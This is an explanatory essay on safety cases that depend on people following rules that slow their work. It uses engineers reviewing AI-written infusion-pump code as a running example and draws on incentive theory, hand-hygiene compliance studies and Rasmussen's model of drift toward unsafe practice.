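# Safety arguments that depend on people following rules that slow their work

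## What it means for a safety argument to rest on compliance

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and period. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and petrochemicals write them before big decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a system into service. Some of these arguments rest on physical facts, such as the thickness of a wall. Others hold only if people keep obeying a rule that slows their work or reduces their output, so they usually have some reason to break it.

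Suppose a firm makes control software for infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and an AI model writes much of the code. A hospital asks why it should believe that the pumps are safe. The firm answers that an engineer reads every AI-written change before anyone merges it into the product. This answer is sensible, but it is also a prediction that a few busy people will keep reading every change, many times a week, for as long as the pumps are on sale.

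### Claims, evidence, warrants and defeaters

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means for the system, and the scope sets the conditions and period for which the case holds, including any assumptions about whether the safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues also insist that the case end in a claim about an outcome. "We follow good review practice" describes a process, and a firm could follow that process perfectly and still ship a dangerous product.

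The argument itself comes apart more finely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, build it from steps, each of which supports a parent claim with subclaims or with evidence. Every step also needs a warrant, a statement that justifies the move from the one to the other (they call it a side-claim). The warrant $W$ and the subclaim $S$ must together entail the parent claim $C$:

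$$W \land S \supset C$$

For the pump firm:

- $S$: an engineer reads every AI-written change before anyone merges it.
- $W$: an engineer who reads a change will catch any dangerous fault in it.
- $C$: no dangerous fault written by the AI model reaches the pump.

If $S$ and $W$ are both true, $C$ follows. The firm's evidence for $S$ would most likely be a log from its merge software showing an engineer's approval of every change. Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured" from "something useful". Here the log measures clicks on an approval button, and the useful claim is that somebody read the code. To get from clicks to reading, the firm needs a further step with its own warrant, roughly that engineers don't approve what they haven't read. Firms can easily leave that step out, because when engineers follow the rule, the changes they approve are also changes they have read.

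A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undo a claim or the step that supports it. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, which uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, distinguishes undermining, rebutting and undercutting defeaters. An undermining defeater attacks a premise, as when engineers are approving changes unread. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion directly, as when a hospital reports an overdose and traces it to an AI-written line of code. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from premise to conclusion. For example, engineers might read every change but miss the model's faults because they look so plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow no unrefuted defeaters in a finished case except those openly accepted as residual risks.

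When a subclaim turns out to be false, Bloomfield and Rushby mark the parent claim as unsupported rather than false. Inferring "the pumps are dangerous" from "nobody is reading the changes" would commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A firm that discovers its engineers have stopped reading the changes has lost its reason for thinking the pumps are safe, but it has not learned that anything is wrong with them. People under pressure can easily mistake the lack of a known fault for good news.

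### Why a rule ranks low among safeguards

Occupational health has a standard ranking of safeguards, and rules come near the bottom. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five levels of safeguards by general effectiveness. The right-hand column below applies each level to the pump firm.

| Level | How it works | At the pump firm |
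|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | No AI-written code in the part that sets the dose |
| Substitution | Swaps in something safer | The model fills in a fixed template and writes no free code |
| Engineered control | Blocks the hazard before it reaches anyone | A mechanical limit on flow, whatever the software commands |
| Administrative control | Changes how people work | An engineer reads every change |
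| Protective equipment | Shields the exposed person | No close match; perhaps a separate alarm that a nurse carries |

NIOSH designed the hierarchy for hazards like solvents and noise, so it fits software only loosely, as the last row shows. But the reason for the ordering applies well to software, because it concerns human effort. According to NIOSH, the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and protective equipment need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". The flow limiter, for example, protects the patient even if nobody is thinking about it just before a release.

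NIOSH describes rules as useful while an employer is still putting better controls in place, and observes that employers often apply them to existing processes whose hazards are poorly controlled. It also notes that engineered controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run. With a rule, most of the burden comes later. The firm can adopt "read every change" by sending an email, but following the rule slows its engineers every working day.

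### The definition

A compliance premise is a premise of an assurance case that is true only while people keep following a rule they are able to break. For the purpose of judging how far an argument can lean on it, three conditions have to hold together:

1. People can break the rule. Nothing physical or technical stops them.
2. They must keep following it for as long as the claim has to hold.
3. Breaking it pays, in time, output, pay or standing, either for the person or for the organisation.

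The pump firm's rule meets all of these conditions. An engineer can press the approval button without opening the change. The safety claim covers every change over the life of the product, so one month of compliance can't establish it. An engineer who skips the twenty-minute read notices the time saved, and the manager notices the earlier release. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the assumption "that people will always follow procedures" among the common pitfalls in managing human failure.

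Arguments of this sort can fail in a way that is hard to see from the document. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Suppose that when the firm signs its assurance case, the engineers really are reading every change and catching the dangerous faults. The argument is then sound. Six months later, the backlog has grown and the engineers only glance at half the changes. The argument is still valid, because validity doesn't depend on what anybody does, but it is no longer sound, even though the pump's design, the AI model and the wording of the rule haven't changed. It is unsound even if every unread change was harmless.

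The same failure can happen even if engineers merge no new code into the pump. If the safety argument for a finished pump depends on a second nurse checking each dose before the first nurse starts the infusion, the argument fails when the nurses stop checking, even though the pump hasn't changed since it left the factory.

People who maintain assurance cases know that the cases go out of date. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, note that changes in operation or environment can invalidate evidence just as design changes can, and they propose a way to highlight the affected parts of the case. But someone has to know about a change before using such a method, and nobody files a change request when reviewers start to skim. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) goes further, treating traditional assurance cases as suitable only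 before deployment because they may become incorrect or obsolete once the system is running.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how "practical drift" can improve performance without visible harm to safety, even though parts of the safety argument have already become invalid. At the pump firm, releases would come faster and complaints would stay flat, so someone watching only those two numbers would conclude that things were going well.

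Part of the difficulty is that the premise concerns the future, while the evidence comes from the past. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that a step may split a claim by time into past, present and future. The firm can produce records for the past and present, but it can only give reasons to expect the reading to continue. Engineered controls can also fail later, as when valves wear out, but people have an added reason to stop complying, because the rule slows their work. This is also why the stated period of a case matters so much, and why Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, advise reviewers to ask for a justified duration of validity.

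### What the definition leaves out

A reviewer who reads every line and misses the fault has complied. The argument fails because its warrant, the claim that reading catches dangerous faults, is wrong, and the remedies are training, better tools and a second reader with other expertise. HSE describes a similar failure in a tunnel that collapsed. The organisation had relied on one expert's experience as its control measure, but the method of working left that expert with no reliable instrument for telling when the tunnel was becoming unstable. Nothing in HSE's account suggests that the expert broke a rule, so stricter enforcement would not have helped.

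In practice, competence and compliance can be hard to separate when a rule uses a vague verb like "read." An engineer who spends two minutes on a change that needs twenty has read it in some sense, and may sincerely report having done so. If the engineer knows the rule calls for more, it makes sense to count the two minutes as a violation. But under a rule this vague, engineers' reading can grow less thorough for a long time before anyone could point to an occasion when someone broke the rule.

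Relying on a single human act also differs from relying on compliance. If the firm's case depends on a chief engineer having tested the flow limiter before the first sale, no later temptation can undo the test once the engineer has done it. Emergency actions are single acts too, though they lie in the future. HSE warns against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. It describes an operator who ignored high-level alarms on a tank because he believed filling took about thirty minutes. Somebody had enlarged the pipe, and the tank overflowed. The operator was mistaken about the filling time; he wasn't trying to save himself work, and there was no daily saving to wear the practice down over months.

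Protection against malicious insiders also needs its own argument. HSE describes violations as intentional but usually well-meaning, and rarely sabotage. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, treats violations aimed at getting a task done as a form of human error, a wider use of "error" than HSE's, and leaves sabotage to disciplinary measures. An engineer who is short of time skips the longest and dullest changes, and a random sample of merges will give a fair idea of how often this happens. A saboteur, however, picks the change that the sample is least likely to catch. Evidence that honest engineers comply therefore shows very little about a saboteur, and background checks and access controls will not ensure that a tired engineer reads the changes.

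### Errors, violations and what people actually do

HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) distinguishes errors from violations by intent. An error is an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and leads to an undesirable outcome. A violation is a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure.

Errors divide into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the person means to do the right thing but does something else. One chemist transposed figures while working out how much inorganic base a reaction needed. The reaction ran with 70% of the required amount, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. In a lapse, the person forgets to do something. A road tanker driver stopped work to answer the telephone, then came back and drove away with the hose still attached. A mistake is a wrong action that the person believes to be right, like that of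 the operator with the overflowing tank.

HSE sorts violations into routine, situational and exceptional. A routine violation has become the group's normal way of working, so a new starter may not realise it is a violation. A situational violation comes from the pressures of the job, such as too little time, too few staff or missing equipment. One steel erector fell 20 metres to his death from a structure where the employer had provided harnesses but nothing to fix them to. Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong and a person knowingly takes a risk to solve a new problem. HSE's example is the improvising at Chernobyl after the reactor's power had fallen dangerously low.

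*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of the psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, uses much the same kinds and ties them to how closely people attend to what they are doing. Routine violations happen out of habit, and situational ones happen when people are consciously following or bending rules. Exceptional violations happen in circumstances so unusual that training offers little guidance. Reason adds an "optimising" kind, in which people break rules for excitement or to relieve boredom, like mariners who pass close to another ship to show off their handling. The routine and situational kinds matter most for the pump firm. Leaving changes unread would probably start as a situational violation in a bad week and then become routine.

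Reason also points out that a violation usually does no damage by itself. The damage comes from an error that someone makes while the safeguard is out of use, and on most days nobody makes one. For example, a change that nobody has read harms a patient only if it contains a fault.

The distinction between errors and violations matters to an assurance case partly because the remedies differ. HSE's advice on errors covers better design, reminders, supervision and independent checks, while its advice on routine violations includes dropping unnecessary rules, making the rest practical, explaining them and improving detection. HSE also cautions that people often mistake the results of poor training for violations, so a firm can end up disciplining engineers it never taught what to look for. The distinction also affects whether reviews are independent. If two reviewers each miss faults through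 ordinary inattention, the second catches some of what the first missed. If both skip the reading because of the same deadline, the second review adds nothing in the week when the firm is merging the most code.

Safety researchers call the job as the rule-writer pictures it "work as imagined" and the job as people perform it "work as done". Reason illustrates the difference with a city park seen from above, where one can see both the paths the landscape architect laid out and the muddy tracks people have made across the grass by taking the shortest way to the bus stop.

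Reason also reports figures from a large petrochemical plant in north-west England. Procedure use was 80% for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, but 30% for solving problems and 10% for maintenance. Only 58% of the 4,000 people surveyed said they had the procedure open in front of them while they did the job. Many kept "black books", private write-ups of how to do each task, which they passed on to newcomers. Both operators (56%) and managers (51%) used them. These are self-reports, and Reason takes the survey from a personal communication, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the managers' use of black books shows that the gap between work as imagined and work as done at this plant was not simply a gap between managers and the shop floor.

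In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought the work could not be finished on time if everyone followed all the rules. British rail crews have "worked to rule" as a form of industrial action, which included taking every rest break they were due but did not normally claim. This delayed trains and left them scattered around the country at the end of the day, because the timetable had depended on people not doing everything the rules entitled or required them to do.

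An assurance case that cites a written procedure as its evidence describes work as imagined. People who write cases for autonomous vehicles and similar systems have met a similar problem. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) discusses proposals to start a case from assumptions about the "world as imagined" and keep correcting it with data from the "world as observed". For a compliance premise, the equivalent data would show what reviewers do with a change when they receive it, which the approval log doesn't record.

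### Hard cases

Suppose that the pump firm configures its merge software to refuse any change without an engineer's approval, but an administrator can switch the refusal off. This lock is an engineered control for ordinary engineers, who have no way to merge without an approval, but only a rule for the administrator. If the administrator answers to the same release date as everyone else, the safety case has a compliance premise that the administrator will leave the lock on. NIOSH describes the most effective engineering controls as those that prevent users from interfering with them, need little action from the user, and do not make the work harder. A lock that an administrator can switch off does not meet the first of these requirements.

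The lock can still be worthwhile. It replaces many opportunities to cheat each week, spread over a whole team, with a few opportunities for one or two people, and the firm can have the software record each of them. But the lock can only force somebody to approve the work, not to read it first. The safety argument therefore still depends fully on the firm's original premise, which a careless author may now describe as an engineered control.

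Some rules take no extra work to follow. Suppose the firm requires engineers to record which AI model wrote each change, and the editing software fills in that field automatically. Leaving it blank would take more effort than following the rule. People could break the rule, and the safety case may need them to follow it for years, but nobody gains by breaking it, so it falls outside the definition. The case should treat it as a rule that can fail through slips or software faults. How much a rule slows work depends on circumstances as well as on the rule itself. If the AI model produces five short changes a day and each takes twelve minutes to read, the reading rule adds an hour of work a day. If a newer model produces fifty, the same rule adds ten hours a day, which is no longer feasible.

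People break some rules because they cannot do their job while following them. Reason's example comes from British Rail, whose rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Sometimes the coupling was too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the only immediate way to do the job was to stand between the wagons as they met. In the railway's last years, what Reason calls an unacceptable number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers. He blames the way rules accumulate. After each accident the authorities prohibit something more, until the rules no longer allow everything the job requires.

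When a rule makes the job impossible, a premise that people will follow it is still a compliance premise, because breaking the rule lets them get the job done. But the premise was already false on the day of signing, rather than becoming false over the next six months, so the argument was never sound. A single reviewer with ten hours of reading in an eight-hour day is in the same position as the shunter, and urging the reviewer to comply won't help. Fixing the cause may not restore compliance either. Reason observes that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier and keep it as a habit, so the firm could hire a second reviewer and find that both skim.

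The last case is a company's promise to follow its own rules. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which Buhl and colleagues describe as organisation-level policies for assessing and mitigating the risks of their systems. A developer might then argue that a system is safe because the company will apply the safeguards its framework promises. Buhl and colleagues note that the safety case must also explain why adhering to the framework keeps the risk acceptable. But the claim that the company will adhere is itself a compliance premise, now about the whole company rather than an engineer. The company can break its promise, must keep it for as long as the safety claim is meant to hold, and may gain months over a competitor by breaking it.

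The premise is weaker for a company than for an engineer, because a company can rewrite its own rule when it finds the rule inconvenient, whereas an engineer who skips a review breaks a rule that someone else wrote. Compliance, measured as the share of occasions on which people follow the rule as written, could therefore stay at 100% while each revision reduces the protection. A developer that rests a safety case on its own policy has to specify which version it is relying on, and treat any later edit as a defeater until someone has shown that the safety claim still holds.

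## Why people break rules that cost them output

An engineer at the pump firm who spends twenty minutes reading each change gets less done than one who skips the reading, and on most days the reading reveals no problems.

### One worker's choice

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. The same reasoning carries over to workplace rules. A purely self-interested worker complies when

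$$c \le \pi F$$

where $c$ is what compliance costs the worker, $\pi$ is the chance that someone catches a worker who doesn't comply, and $F$ is the penalty. To take some invented numbers, suppose that reading a change costs an engineer 20 dollars' worth of effort. A manager investigates 1 approval in 100, and an engineer who skipped the read loses a bonus of 500 dollars. Skipping saves 20 dollars and carries an expected penalty of 5, so the engineer skips. The firm could close the gap by investigating 4 approvals in 100, or by raising the penalty to 2,000 dollars.

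Now suppose the firm learns about a skipped read only when a fault turns up in a hospital. If 1 change in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and the firm traces half of those faults back to the reviewer, then $\pi$ is 1 in 2,000 and the penalty has to reach 40,000 dollars. If a newer AI model makes fewer mistakes, the penalty has to be higher still.

Becker's inequality leaves out a lot of what makes people follow rules. Engineers may take pride in careful work, care what their colleagues think, or believe that the rule protects patients. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey largely because they regard an authority as legitimate, and less because they fear punishment. One can add a term $m$ for whatever the worker gets out of complying for its own sake:

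$$c \le \pi F + m$$

In the example with the manager, $m$ has to be worth at least 15 dollars per change. Habit fits less neatly into this calculation, because an engineer who always opens the file isn't weighing anything up. Habit probably keeps the engineer following the rule until a bad week makes them question whether to bother.

This model risks being empty, because someone can always pick a value of $m$ afterwards that explains what people did. The inequality is useful only with some independent idea of how $m$ behaves, especially whether it grows when complying means losing more output. If it doesn't, people can follow a rule happily in a quiet month and break it in a busy one, even if their values haven't changed.

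How much of a burden a rule is also depends on what else the organisation asks of people. In work on computer security, Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham (2008) proposed that staff have a "compliance budget", a limit on the total burden they will accept from security rules before they start to cut corners. At the pump firm, a new rule about passwords or time sheets could therefore make engineers read code less carefully, even though the rule about reading code hasn't changed. An assurance case that examines each rule separately would miss this effect.

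### Rewarding output when nobody measures care

Employers often make a safety rule more costly for workers to follow by paying them for the work it slows down. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed this with a multitask model, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. Effort spent on one task makes effort on the others more tiring or leaves less time for them. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the others.

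At the pump firm, managers can count merged changes but can't easily tell how well anyone read them. Suppose the firm investigates approvals as before, so the expected penalty for skipping a read is 5 dollars, and an engineer's pride in the work is worth another 15. Together these just cover the 20 dollars of effort that a read costs. For reasons unrelated to review, the firm then introduces a bonus of 30 dollars for each change an engineer writes and merges. An engineer can produce one in the twenty minutes a read takes, so reading somebody else's change now costs 50 dollars, counting the lost bonus. The engineer still has only 20 dollars' worth of reasons to do it, so the bonus undoes the rule.

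Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with flat pay than with strong rewards for the part of the job that is easy to measure. This depends on workers being willing to put in some effort without extra pay, which is roughly what $m$ stands for above. If a firm's engineers would take no care on a flat salary, abolishing the bonus would not improve safety.

The pump firm could reward careful checking too, but that can also go wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which studies people making decisions with AI help, reports that well-designed incentives can improve decisions, but badly designed ones can distort behaviour and worsen performance. The firm would have to find something to reward that reflects whether the engineer read the change, which is difficult.

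### Paying people to check a reliable machine

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call one version of this difficulty the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system's work rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. Even when a person and an AI system together would give the best results, a rational firm might delay adopting the better system, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

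Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result, of which they say Bastani and Cachon's can be seen as a special case. In their model, an AI assistant gets a task wrong with probability $p$. A worker chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1, which has a cost, and catches an error with probability $q(e)$. The final output is then correct with probability

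$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

The employer can't see the worker's effort and pays according to whether the output is correct. If the AI system's error rate $p$ is 1 in 1,000, a worker who submits its answers without checking them is right 99.9% of the time, while one who checks everything perfectly is right 100% of the time. Pay based on accuracy therefore has to motivate all the checking through a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

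For workers who are indifferent to risk and pay that rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment per task must be at least

$$\frac{C}{p}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Cleverer formulas, such as a bonus for a perfect month, don't remove the problem. For any rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for an extra correct output, the required payment still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The minimum they can prove in this general case is much gentler, though. For a worker indifferent to risk it grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, so going from 1 error in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies it by about 2.3 instead of 50.

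Suppose that a check costs the worker 20 dollars of effort and always finds any fault. One firm pays only when a check finds a fault. Another firm can't tell who fixed what, so it pays for every change that turns out to be correct. To make checking worthwhile, both firms have to set the payment at 20 dollars divided by the fault rate, but the second firm spends more because it pays that amount on far more changes.

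| Fault rate | Payment needed (dollars) | Average cost per change if the firm pays only for faults found (dollars) | Average cost per change if the firm pays for every correct change (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

Over 1,000 changes at the lower fault rate, the firm that pays for faults found spends about $20,000, and the firm that pays for correct output spends $20 million. The paradox is therefore this expensive only if the employer can't tell whether a worker corrected the AI system's output or the system was right all along. The pump firm is in a better position because its merge software could record what each reviewer changed.

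The result also depends on a limit on punishment. Without one, a firm could pay 20 dollars per change and take back 20,000 for every fault that slipped through, which would motivate the same checking at an average cost of 20 dollars. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that payments can't fall below zero. That assumption seems reasonable for most jobs, since few employees could pay 20,000 dollars for one mistake.

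Paying engineers for each fault they find has problems, even if it looks cheap on average. An engineer who checks 1,000 changes a year at a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 has a better than one in three chance of finding nothing. Most people dislike that much risk in their income, so the reward would have to be more than 20,000 dollars. The reward would also give engineers a reason to argue that trivial flaws are dangerous faults, or to ask a friend to plant one. And if they underestimate the fault rate, even a reward based on the true rate won't be enough.

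Finding a fault can also be unwelcome simply because somebody then has to fix it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to verify the result. In the model, a worker who detects an error spends extra effort redoing the task. If redoing a faulty change takes the pump firm's reviewer another 200 dollars' worth of effort, the reward for finding a fault has to rise from 400 to 600 dollars at a fault rate of 1 in 20. At 1 in 1,000 it rises only from 20,000 to 20,200 dollars, so the effort of redoing work matters mostly when faults are common.

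Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors deliberately. The employer makes the AI assistant give a wrong answer on a random share $\rho$ of tasks, where it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus $b$ to workers who correct it. The worker then chooses effort so that

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

where $\mu(b)$ is the value the worker puts on the bonus, $q'(e)$ is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and $c'(e)$ is what that effort costs. The AI system's natural error rate doesn't appear in the equation. If the pump firm plants a fault in 1 change in 20 and pays 400 dollars for each one caught, checking is worth 20 dollars per change however good the AI model becomes.

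This works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted fault without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI system's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce. A medical device firm would also have to be very sure it had removed every planted fault before release. The scheme has had little testing on people. Yin and colleagues' experiments use survey and protein data, and use the model itself to calculate how workers would respond, so they can't show whether tired reviewers would behave as the equation predicts.

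There is some evidence that people check less when an AI system seems reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. But they also found that people gave those predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own judgement. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result from a study of hundreds of radiologists by Moehring and collaborators. The radiologists performed about the same on average with an AI diagnostic tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. A worker who only wanted to save effort would have copied the tool. So free-riding seems to explain reduced effort in some settings, but it doesn't fully explain how people work with AI.

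Most of the difficulty would disappear if the employer could observe effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a contract as a scheme that ties pay to performance to get people to exert effort. An employer who could see the effort could pay 20 dollars for each careful read, and the fault rate wouldn't matter. But the effort of reading code takes place in the engineer's head. The firm could measure how long a file stays open and pay for that, but Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that engineers would then leave files open while they do something else. Making the check easier, which Cachon also recommends, may be more promising. If a better display halves the effort of a read, it also halves the reward or penalty the firm needs.

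### What hospitals learned from hand-washing

Hand-washing is easier to observe than reading, and hospitals have studied it heavily. Staff have to clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient and after contact with body fluids. Each wash takes a little time, and much of the benefit goes to a patient who will probably never know about it. Researchers usually measure compliance by dividing the number of times staff cleaned their hands by the number of times they could have. *Not in their hands only* describes a review of 96 studies by Erasmus and colleagues (2010) that used this measure.

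Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals over three years and more than 13.7 million occasions for hand-washing. Sensors on soap and sanitiser dispensers read badges worn by the staff, who were expected to wash on entering and leaving a patient's room if they stayed at least 20 seconds (The Pharmaceutical Journal). Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points between the start and end of a typical 12-hour shift. A 2015 summary of the study on AHRQ PSNet, a US government health agency's site, gives average compliance as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last.

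Compliance fell more steeply when the work was more intense and when people had worked more hours in the preceding week. Longer breaks between shifts brought it back up. This is the kind of evidence needed for the inequality with $m$. The rule, the badges and the staff stayed much the same over a shift, while the burden of one more wash presumably grew as people got tired and busy. Whatever kept them washing in the morning didn't grow enough by the evening to offset that added burden.

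Dai and colleagues explain the result differently than an economist would. They think demanding work uses up the mental resources people need for self-control. In Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*, Dai also says that caregivers under pressure may focus on primary tasks, such as giving out medication, and treat hand-washing as a lower priority. The badge data can't show which explanation is right, because the record is the same whether a nurse forgot to wash or decided not to. Many of the missed washes may be lapses, as defined in the previous section, rather than violations. The difference matters to a hospital choosing between shorter shifts and stricter penalties.

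Hourly workload seems to matter too. In *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, Chang, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) analysed 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene that observers recorded in 2005 and 2006. Compliance stayed around 40% until staff faced about 30 occasions an hour, and then dropped, which looks rather like a compliance budget running out. Chang and colleagues also cite an estimate that 12 intensive care staff would between them need 4 hours of an 8-hour shift to comply fully using alcohol rub. Another study they cite, of emergency trauma care, found an average of 34 occasions per patient and compliance of 7%.

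But part of the drop in compliance came from a change in who was working. Doctors accounted for more of the occasions at busier times, and they complied less than nurses at every level of workload. As workload rose, nurses' compliance didn't change significantly and doctors' compliance went up. After adjusting for the type of worker, glove use and isolation precautions, Chang and colleagues found that the odds of compliance were about 7% lower at high workload than at low, compared with 13% before adjustment. So a fall in average compliance as workload rises doesn't prove that each person complies less under pressure.

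People also seem more willing to wash their hands when they are protecting themselves. *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance* covers 712 occasions in four intensive care units. Staff complied 61.7% of the time when washing mainly protected the worker and 42.5% when it mainly protected the patient. Washing takes similar time and effort either way, so the difference suggests that self-interest plays a part. The comparison isn't clean, because a nurse who has just touched something unpleasant has a visible reminder to wash, and a nurse about to touch a patient may be in a hurry.

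*Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that compliance at one hospital fell from 90.27% to 82.56% after the pandemic, and suggests that staff may have become less worried about catching the disease. If so, the high rate had depended partly on fear, and it would have been a mistake to expect that rate to last.

### Will people always break a costly rule?

One can now state the pessimistic argument in full:

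1. Following the rule costs the worker something each time.
2. Most of the benefit goes to somebody else.
3. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is smaller than the cost of following it.
4. On each occasion, people do whatever serves their own interests best.
5. Therefore, people will break the rule.

By definition, any compliance premise involves a rule that slows the worker down. The benefit usually goes to somebody else, although the figures from intensive care show that who benefits can vary within a single rule. Whether the expected penalty is too small depends on the organisation. It is likely to be too small where effort is hard to see and failures are rare, as with the review of AI-written code, but a firm can change that by investigating enough approvals.

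The weak point of the pessimistic argument is its claim that people always act in their own interests. Many people follow rules that slow their work even when nobody is watching, and Tyler's work on legitimacy offers one reason why. The caregivers Dai and colleagues studied still cleaned their hands about a third of the time in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, though the argument implies they had little reason to.

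Nurses are perhaps the best counterexample. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* (Saad, Henig and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,736 occasions for hand-washing in nine departments of a Tel Aviv hospital between 2017 and 2019. Overall compliance was 78.3%, and it fell by about 2% for every 10% rise in bed occupancy. The decline was significant among doctors and healthcare assistants but not among nurses. Saad and colleagues point to nurses' more thorough training and to earlier research in which nurses described preventing infection as a core professional duty that their colleagues expect of them. According to Wharton's summary of the contracting paradox, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI system rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' theorem can't support that claim, because it assumes workers care only about money and effort. The results for nurses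 give some reason to doubt the claim.

I would not put too much weight on them, though.

The difference between nurses and the other groups was not statistically significant, so the nurses' compliance may have fallen slightly too. The observers also worked in plain view, which tends to make people behave better. In Dai and colleagues' study, where compliance did fall, 65% of the caregivers were nurses.

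People won't necessarily break a rule that reduces their output, but anyone whose safety argument assumes they will follow it has to show why. If the penalty for breaking the rule doesn't outweigh the output lost by following it, something else has to make people comply every time, for as long as the safety claim has to hold. The assurance case should identify what that is, whether training, professional pride or the opinion of colleagues, and give evidence that it still works when people are busy.

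Evidence of good average compliance isn't enough for a safety argument, because people may skip the rule where it matters most. Suppose the pump firm merges 10,000 changes, of which 10 contain a dangerous fault, and its engineers read 80% of them. If they skip changes at random, they will miss about 2 of the faults. If they skip the longest and most complicated fifth of the changes, and those contain half of the faults, they will miss 5. Something like this may happen in hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that the busiest periods, when compliance was lowest, also had a larger share of tasks involving open wounds and sterile procedures.

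## How small departures become normal practice

An engineer at the pump firm who leaves one change unread has chosen to break the rule. If most of the team does the same for a year, skipping the read has become a routine violation, and the engineers may no longer be deciding to break the rule at all. A model of a single worker weighing effort against penalties doesn't explain how a group gets to that point.

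### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. The organisation fails economically past the first edge, people have more work than they will accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third.

Inside that space, people have a lot of freedom. Written instructions can't cover every detail of a job, and whoever writes them has often thought about one task in isolation, while the worker has several going at once. So people vary how they work from day to day. At the pump firm, one engineer might read only the lines that changed, while another leaves the longest changes until Friday afternoon. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

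Managers press for efficiency and workers notice which variations in their work save effort, so the efficient and easy variations tend to survive. Random variation alone would have no consistent direction, but these two pressures push work away from the limits of acceptable cost and workload and towards the limit of safe operation. If work crosses that limit and nobody can undo the step, an accident may follow.

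People can tell when they are near the first two edges, because a manager sees the monthly accounts and an engineer knows what a ten-hour day is like. Nobody at the firm has a comparable sign that the reading has become too cursory, so they have to guess where the third edge lies.

That edge can also move without any change in what the person nearest to it does. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so breaking one layer has no immediate, visible effect. Suppose that 1 AI-written change in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault, that engineers catch nine in ten of these faults by reading the changes, and that a separate test team catches nine in ten of the rest. Then 1 change in 100,000 reaches hospitals with a dangerous fault. An engineer who skips the reading raises the risk for that change to 1 in 10,000. If the testers have also stopped checking, perhaps because they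 trust the engineers to read, the risk for an unread change is 1 in 1,000. Rasmussen therefore expected layered protection to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

He saw this pattern in the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers let too many people aboard, and operations managers put crews under time pressure. They worked in separate departments and companies, and each was trying to keep costs down. None could see how much of the ferry's safety margin the others had used.

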